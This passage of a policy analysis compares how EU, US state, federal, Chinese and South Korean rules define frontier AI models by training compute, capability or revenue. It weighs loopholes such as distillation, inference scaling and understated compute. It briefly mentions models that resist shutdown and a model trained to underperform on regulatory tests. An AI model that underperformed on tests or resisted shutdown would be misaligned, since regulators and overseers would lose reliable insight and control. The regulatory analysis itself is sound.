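Suppose the company releases the pretrained model on day 24 and an improved version after the reinforcement learning. The FRONTIER Act's count includes the training that a developer applies to "a preceding foundation model". This wording treats the two versions as separate models, and the state laws count in much the same way. The first version therefore stays outside these laws even while the company still sells it, and only the second needs a report at release. In the EU, both versions count as one model, which has been subject to the systemic-risk duties throughout.

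The company could also split the reinforcement learning between three copies of the pretrained model, one each for programming, law and medicine. Each copy would receive 1 × 10^25 operations, bringing its total to 9 × 10^25. The company would have used the same 1.1 × 10^26 operations overall without producing a frontier model under the American definitions. It could offer all three models through one chat window that sends each question to the most suitable one. A regulator might argue that the three form a single model, but the definitions do not clearly support that. The split would not help in the EU, where each copy would be at nine times the threshold.

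The results would vary even more if a different company carried out the reinforcement learning. Its 3 × 10^25 operations are 37.5% of the original training compute, which is above the EU's one-third threshold, so the company would become the provider of the modified model there, with all the systemic-risk duties. In California it would probably not be a frontier developer, because its own computing is well below 10^26 operations. Under South Korea's draft notice, it could have every safety duty for the finished system, while the original developer would have none.

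The proposed pause would forbid the reinforcement learning even if the pretrained model were already on sale. Teknófilo's *La carrera de la IA podría tener un nuevo freno* reports an exception for training that removes a prohibited capability or makes a system inoperative. A developer could therefore train a model to stop resisting shutdown, but not to write better software. This distinction would be hard to enforce, since one round of training can do both.

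### What the rules have in common

For both runs, the enforceable duties apply around the end of training or later. Even the EU, which asks for notice earliest, does not make the developer wait for an answer.

The rules in force also leave it to the developer to decide how much catastrophic risk is acceptable. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compared nine texts: six state bills, the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice and two frameworks that companies wrote or agreed to. All nine call for developers to write and publish a safety framework and to assess and reduce risks. CSIS also found that the state measures that became law were the modest ones that resembled what companies already did. That helps explain why Run A's developer could comply without changing the size of its run. Companies helped shape several of the nine texts, so the agreement among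 them is weaker evidence that these measures are sufficient.

The powers to stop something under these laws usually apply to the supply of a model. The European Commission can order a withdrawal and Chinese officials can suspend a chatbot, but Run A could continue after either decision. CSIS concluded that mandatory shutdown provisions had lost support after the veto of SB 1047, because none of the newer bills it examined in California, Illinois, Michigan and New York contained one. But its analysis ends in June 2026. In July, the FRONTIER Act revived a power to halt development, and in November the California administration recommended a state shutdown power.

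### Where the rules differ

The threshold matters most for models slightly smaller than Run B. A run of 5 × 10^25 operations would fall under the EU's systemic-risk duties and the proposed pause, but not under the state laws, South Korea's safety duties or the FRONTIER Act, even if the developer were as rich as the one in Run A and the model just as capable.

Revenue tests matter more for new companies. If a start-up with no sales carried out Run A, it would have the same duties in the EU but only the lighter duties in the three states. The commentary on the FRONTIER Act praises the bill for closing this gap, although the start-up would still need no framework, auditor or assessor.

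By the same commentary's estimate, the FRONTIER Act's top tier would contain about five companies. Representative Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican who co-sponsors the bill, defended this focus on a "handful of companies" in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill measures revenue and spending on the first day of each month, so a company could enter the top tier during a training run and would then have at least 90 days to hire an assessor. If Run A's developer first qualified on 1 February, it would have until at least 2 May, five weeks after training ended.

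If the developer never released Run A's model and used it only to build a successor, its duties would again vary by jurisdiction. California and New York would still require regular summaries of the risks. China's generative AI rules would not apply, and it is uncertain whether the EU's or South Korea's would. The FRONTIER Act would cover internal use, and the bill may soon be expanded. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that Representative Lori Trahan is reworking the bill, but that its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, has not agreed to her changes. Her version would add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement.

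Legislators have repeatedly disagreed about outside checks. According to CSIS, California added an audit requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 but removed it before passage, and New York dropped one from its signed law. Illinois kept its requirement, and the Michigan bill H.B. 4668 contains one. Only the FRONTIER Act would also have a licensed outsider assess whether Run A's safeguards were good enough.

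The rules also define harm differently. If Run A's model could manipulate voters on a large scale but could not help with weapons or cyberattacks, the developer would have to address the risk of manipulation in the EU, whose rules cover manipulation and violations of rights. It could leave that risk out of its California framework, because the American state laws focus on deaths, serious injuries and damage above $1 billion.

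## Whether training compute is a sound basis for a legal limit

Training compute is a good basis for deciding which developers must report to an authority, but a much weaker basis for deciding which models to ban, because mistakes under a ban do more harm. If the threshold covers a harmless model, a reporting rule takes up some of the developer's staff time, while a ban prevents the model from being trained and rules out any medical or scientific use it might have had. If the threshold misses a dangerous model, officials remain uninformed under a reporting rule, but a ban fails at its main purpose.

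A US Treasury rule on American investment in Chinese technology companies, though it doesn't restrict training itself, already sets a higher compute threshold for banning deals than for requiring notice of them. According to Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn's *Beyond FLOPs*, investors must notify the Treasury of certain deals involving AI systems trained with more than 10^23 operations. The rule forbids certain deals only above 10^25 operations, a hundred times the notice threshold, or above 10^24 for systems trained mainly on biological sequences.

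### The case for a compute limit

Developers can calculate a training run's total compute in advance, so a law can forbid the run before it produces anything dangerous. A run of 10^26 operations costs roughly $208 million, so nobody would carry one out by accident. Officials can also easily sort planned runs by compute alone.

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper from MIRI, gives another reason to act at the training stage. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but a cluster of a few chips can run the finished model. The parameters of the leading open models take up about a terabyte, so they are easy to copy, and a government would struggle to prove to a rival that every copy was gone. If training is the last point at which officials can easily stop a dangerous model, forbidding some harmless runs may be justified.

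Barnett also says that such a ban can work only if dangerous models require large clusters that officials can monitor, and if any model trained below the threshold is safe. Most objections to a compute limit dispute one of these two conditions.

### More computation when the model is in use

A developer can make up for a smaller training run by using more computation to produce each answer, a process called inference. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* estimates that using 100 to 1,000 times more compute for inference usually reduces the training compute needed by a factor of about 100. For mathematics and coding, using 100,000 to a million times more for inference can reduce it by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000.

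These figures come from a 2023 Epoch AI study that one of the paper's authors co-wrote, and the paper includes no new experiments. The data show how much a model improves when it produces many answers and a procedure picks the best. On one mathematics benchmark, ten times as many answers helped about as much as five times the training compute. On a coding benchmark, 1,000 times as much inference compute helped as much as somewhat more than 100 times the training compute. The paper acknowledges that researchers did not design these experiments to measure savings in training compute.

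Suppose a developer trains a model with 10^24 operations. By the paper's estimate, such a model normally uses about 10^11 operations for each token it produces. With 1,000 times more, it might match a model trained with 10^26 operations, while its own training compute stays at a tenth of the EU threshold. (The paper's own example goes from 10^11 to 10^15 and calls this three factors of ten, but it is four.)

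The usual reply, that this loophole is too expensive to use, holds for ordinary commerce but much less for a determined attacker with access to the model. A 1,000-token answer would take 10^17 operations instead of 10^14. That is about four minutes on one chip at the speed assumed earlier, and would cost roughly 21 cents. A company that served a billion such answers a day would spend over $200 million daily, so it would probably prefer to train a larger model. Someone who wanted a thousand answers about a pathogen would pay about $210.

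In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo warned in January 2025 that laws built around large pretraining runs would lose force as companies turned to models that reason at length before answering. Such models have since become normal, but no later study seems to have measured the trade-off for them. Ansari, writing in September 2026 about controls on inference, repeats the hundredfold saving as an illustration. The available chips can now do more inference, however. Epoch AI reported on 18 November that capacity for running AI agents had grown 4.6 times in a year, while computing capacity had grown 2.6 times.

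Developers can use extra inference to make up for less training compute. A reporting law can address this by having them report how their models perform with extra inference. Under a training cap, the legislature would have to limit inference as well, or set the cap far enough below the danger level to allow for a hundredfold reduction in training compute.

### A fixed threshold after three years

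Developers also learn to reach the same capability with less training. Estimates of how fast this happens differ enormously:

- The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a 2024 study that found a fall of two to six times a year.
- *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post, collects several estimates of about three to four times a year, including one by Dario Amodei.
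- Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of ten times a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between two and fifty.
- MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* has the highest figure of the four.

The table shows what a capability that needs exactly 10^26 operations today would need in three years. The costs also reflect an assumed 49% yearly improvement in chip performance per dollar, the rate in Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). The times are for 1,000 of today's chips.

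| Yearly fall in compute needed | Operations needed after three years | Time on 1,000 chips | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fall | 10^26 | 8 years | $63 million |
| 2 times | 1.25 × 10^25 | 1 year | $7.9 million |
| 3 times | 3.7 × 10^24 | 3½ months | $2.3 million |
| 10 times | 10^23 | 3 days | $63,000 |
| 60 times | 4.6 × 10^20 | 19 minutes | $290 |

Even at the slowest rate of improvement, a developer could reach the capability with an eighth of the compute that a 10^26 cap allows. At the middle rate, a small company could reach it in a few days.

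Meanwhile, Epoch AI finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, a rate that would multiply it by 125 in three years. A reporting rule aimed at the most advanced models therefore needs a threshold that rises over time. If a legislature turned that threshold into a ban aimed at a dangerous capability, it would inherit a number that officials had been raising when the ban needed it to fall.

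### How good the efficiency estimates are

The extreme figures deserve caution. MIRI calculated its estimate from models' estimated training compute and their scores on a capability index. For each capability level, the author selected the models that had reached it with less compute than any previous model had, and fitted a line to show how fast the compute required fell. The author then averaged the lines using subjective weights.

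Such lines often rest on only a few models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which uses a similar method, warns that a careless reading of its data could imply a yearly improvement of more than 200 million times (5^12). Epoch AI considers the published estimates generally weak, partly because companies keep their compute secret and few studies capture improvements made after pretraining.

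Another reply is that efficiency gains may depend on scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the measured gains between 2017 and 2023 to the switch from LSTMs, an older type of network, to the transformers that language models use today, and to a better balance between a model's size and the amount of its training data. Both changes help more in larger training runs. At 10^15 operations, a modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM, and at 3 × 10^16 it was 26 times as efficient.

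If that pattern holds, part of the apparent progress came from building bigger models, so a cap on size would slow that progress and take longer to become obsolete. But the experiments stopped at 10^18 operations, and the study extrapolates to 10^23. The experiments also leave out better training data, which Epoch AI thinks may account for much of the improvement. Barnett, who supports a cap, expects that governments would probably have to restrict some AI research to hold back progress for more than a few months.

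### Capable models below the threshold

Some of the savings in compute come from distillation, in which a developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a large "teacher". Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with about 3% of the training compute. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* assumes that distillation cuts training compute by up to a factor of ten and suggests that thresholds should be ten times lower for distilled models.

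Under a reporting rule, a developer could train a teacher above the threshold, keep it secret and sell only the student. A cap would make that teacher illegal, but it would not remove teachers that already exist. If Grok 4 took 5 × 10^26 operations, as Epoch AI estimates, a student that matched it with a tenth of the compute would need 5 × 10^25, half of what a 10^26 cap allows. A law could count the teacher's compute towards the student's total, as Anthony Aguirre proposes, but then almost any model trained on text from a large chatbot might exceed the cap.

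Distillation is a smaller problem for a cap meant to prevent new capabilities than for one meant to contain existing ones. It mostly transfers capabilities that a larger model already has, so its effect would diminish if nobody could train more capable models to distill from.

A newer model can also be better than its predecessor with less training. Outside estimates suggest that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, released earlier in 2025, though the company has not published either total. If the estimates are right, a cap set between the two would have forbidden the weaker model and allowed the stronger one. A defender of caps could fairly answer that OpenAI would probably have got a still better model by applying GPT-5's methods on a larger scale. This shows that a cap holds back each generation of methods, but not that the models below it are safe.

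Specialised models can be dangerous even when trained with a tiny fraction of the compute that any proposed cap would allow. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes MegaSyn, a drug-discovery tool that researchers set to look for the most toxic molecules instead of the least toxic. In under six hours it produced tens of thousands of candidates, some predicted to be at least as deadly as known chemical warfare agents. A separate threshold for biological or chemical models would help only if such models needed a distinctive amount of compute, and many do not.

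### Developers' own counts

Regulators rely on developers to report their own training compute. A cap would give developers a much stronger reason to understate it than a reporting rule does, because a false figure could let them proceed with a training run worth hundreds of millions of dollars rather than just avoid paperwork.

Cloud companies' billing records are the most readily available check, according to Ansari. But they record chip-hours, and converting those into operations requires knowing how many operations a second each chip sustained. A run of 10^26 operations takes 69 million chip-hours if each chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second. At 3 × 10^14, the same number of chip-hours would produce only 7.5 × 10^25 operations. A regulator enforcing a reporting duty could ask the developer to explain the difference, but under a cap it would determine whether the developer had committed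 an offence.

Billing records also cover one cloud company at a time and leave out chips that a developer owns. Software has recognised AI training from a cluster's power use and network traffic with 95% accuracy across ten types of model, using data from cooperative users. Nobody has systematically tested it against a developer that disguises its work. Nvidia's H100 chips already contain counters that track operations, but Nvidia designed them for debugging, and software can access them. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop tamper-resistant controls, and another four years to deploy them widely enough.

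A legislature could simplify the calculation of training compute by assuming that every chip runs at full speed throughout training. An inspector would then need only the number of chips, their type and the dates of the run. For a run at 40% of full speed, this method would give a total two and a half times the actual figure, so the cap would have to be higher to allow the same runs.

### Testing capability instead

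The best argument for capability tests is that they measure something much closer to the danger than training compute is. A model that can help build a biological weapon is dangerous whether that ability came from a huge training run, a clever method, training on another model's outputs or extra computing power when the model is used.

The main fault of limits based on capability is that a developer can test a capability only once the model is at least partly trained, and by then someone may already have copied the parameters. Forecasts from smaller models are a poor basis for forbidding a training run, since some abilities appear abruptly as models grow.

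The tests are also less reliable than a count of operations. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes that testing has no standard method, that small changes in wording can alter a result, and that showing a model lacks an ability is much harder than showing it has one. A developer could train a model to do badly on the tests that trigger the law. Thorough testing is also expensive, so a law that required it for models of every size would burden universities and small firms.

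### Regulating companies by revenue or spending

A rule based on a company's finances applies before any model exists, and an auditor can check it from the accounts. It also covers everything the company does, so developers cannot avoid it by distilling a model or moving work from training to inference. Spending on AI is a better basis for such a rule than California's revenue test, because it covers start-ups with nothing to sell yet.

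Regulators cannot judge a particular model by the size of the company training it. A ban on training by companies above a certain revenue would stop their translation tools as well as their most dangerous projects, while a smaller rival could still pursue the same projects. Financial tests make sense for deciding who can afford an audit or a safety team, but they cannot define what a ban forbids.

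### Revising the threshold on a schedule

Regular revision would keep a compute threshold simple while correcting for its age. How well this works depends on how often officials revise it. If the compute needed for a capability falls by a factor of three each year, a threshold that officials update every two years will be nine times too high just before each revision. If the compute needed falls by a factor of ten each year, the threshold will be a hundred times too high.

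Some researchers would adjust the limit automatically, much as governments adjust pensions for inflation. A law might set it at "10^25 operations at 2023 efficiency" and let the figure fall each year. But the adjustment needs an official measure of efficiency, and the estimates above range from a twofold to a sixtyfold improvement a year. If the rate were set too low, the cap would be ineffective, and if it were set too high, the cap would soon forbid harmless work. Developers would also need to know whether a run that was lawful when it started could continue after the limit fell.

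### The triggers applied to four cases

| Case | Compute above 10^26 | Dangerous capability | Company revenue above $500 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather model, 2 × 10^26 operations, large company | Covered, unless the law exempts specialised models | Not covered | Covered |
| Distilled model, 5 × 10^25 operations, able to help with a biological weapon, large company | Missed | Covered once someone tests it | Covered |
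| The same distilled model from a start-up with no sales | Missed | Covered once someone tests it | Missed |
| First day of a run of 10^27 operations, large company | Covered, if the law counts planned compute | Nothing to test yet | Covered |

For a reporting duty, a legislature can combine all three and accept that they will cover too many models. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn want clear criteria because a test with many qualitative parts would leave developers uncertain. A developer who is unsure whether a reporting duty applies can file a report anyway, but a ban must define more exactly which models it covers.

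A law could use compute to determine which developers must test their models, and the test results to determine whether training may continue. A developer planning 10^27 operations would have to pause after every 10^26, or about every 29 days on the 100,000-chip cluster, and show an inspector that the model had not acquired a forbidden ability. This would be prior approval in stages, and it would allow large models that are harmless. It would still miss the start-up's distilled model, and it would be only as reliable as the tests.
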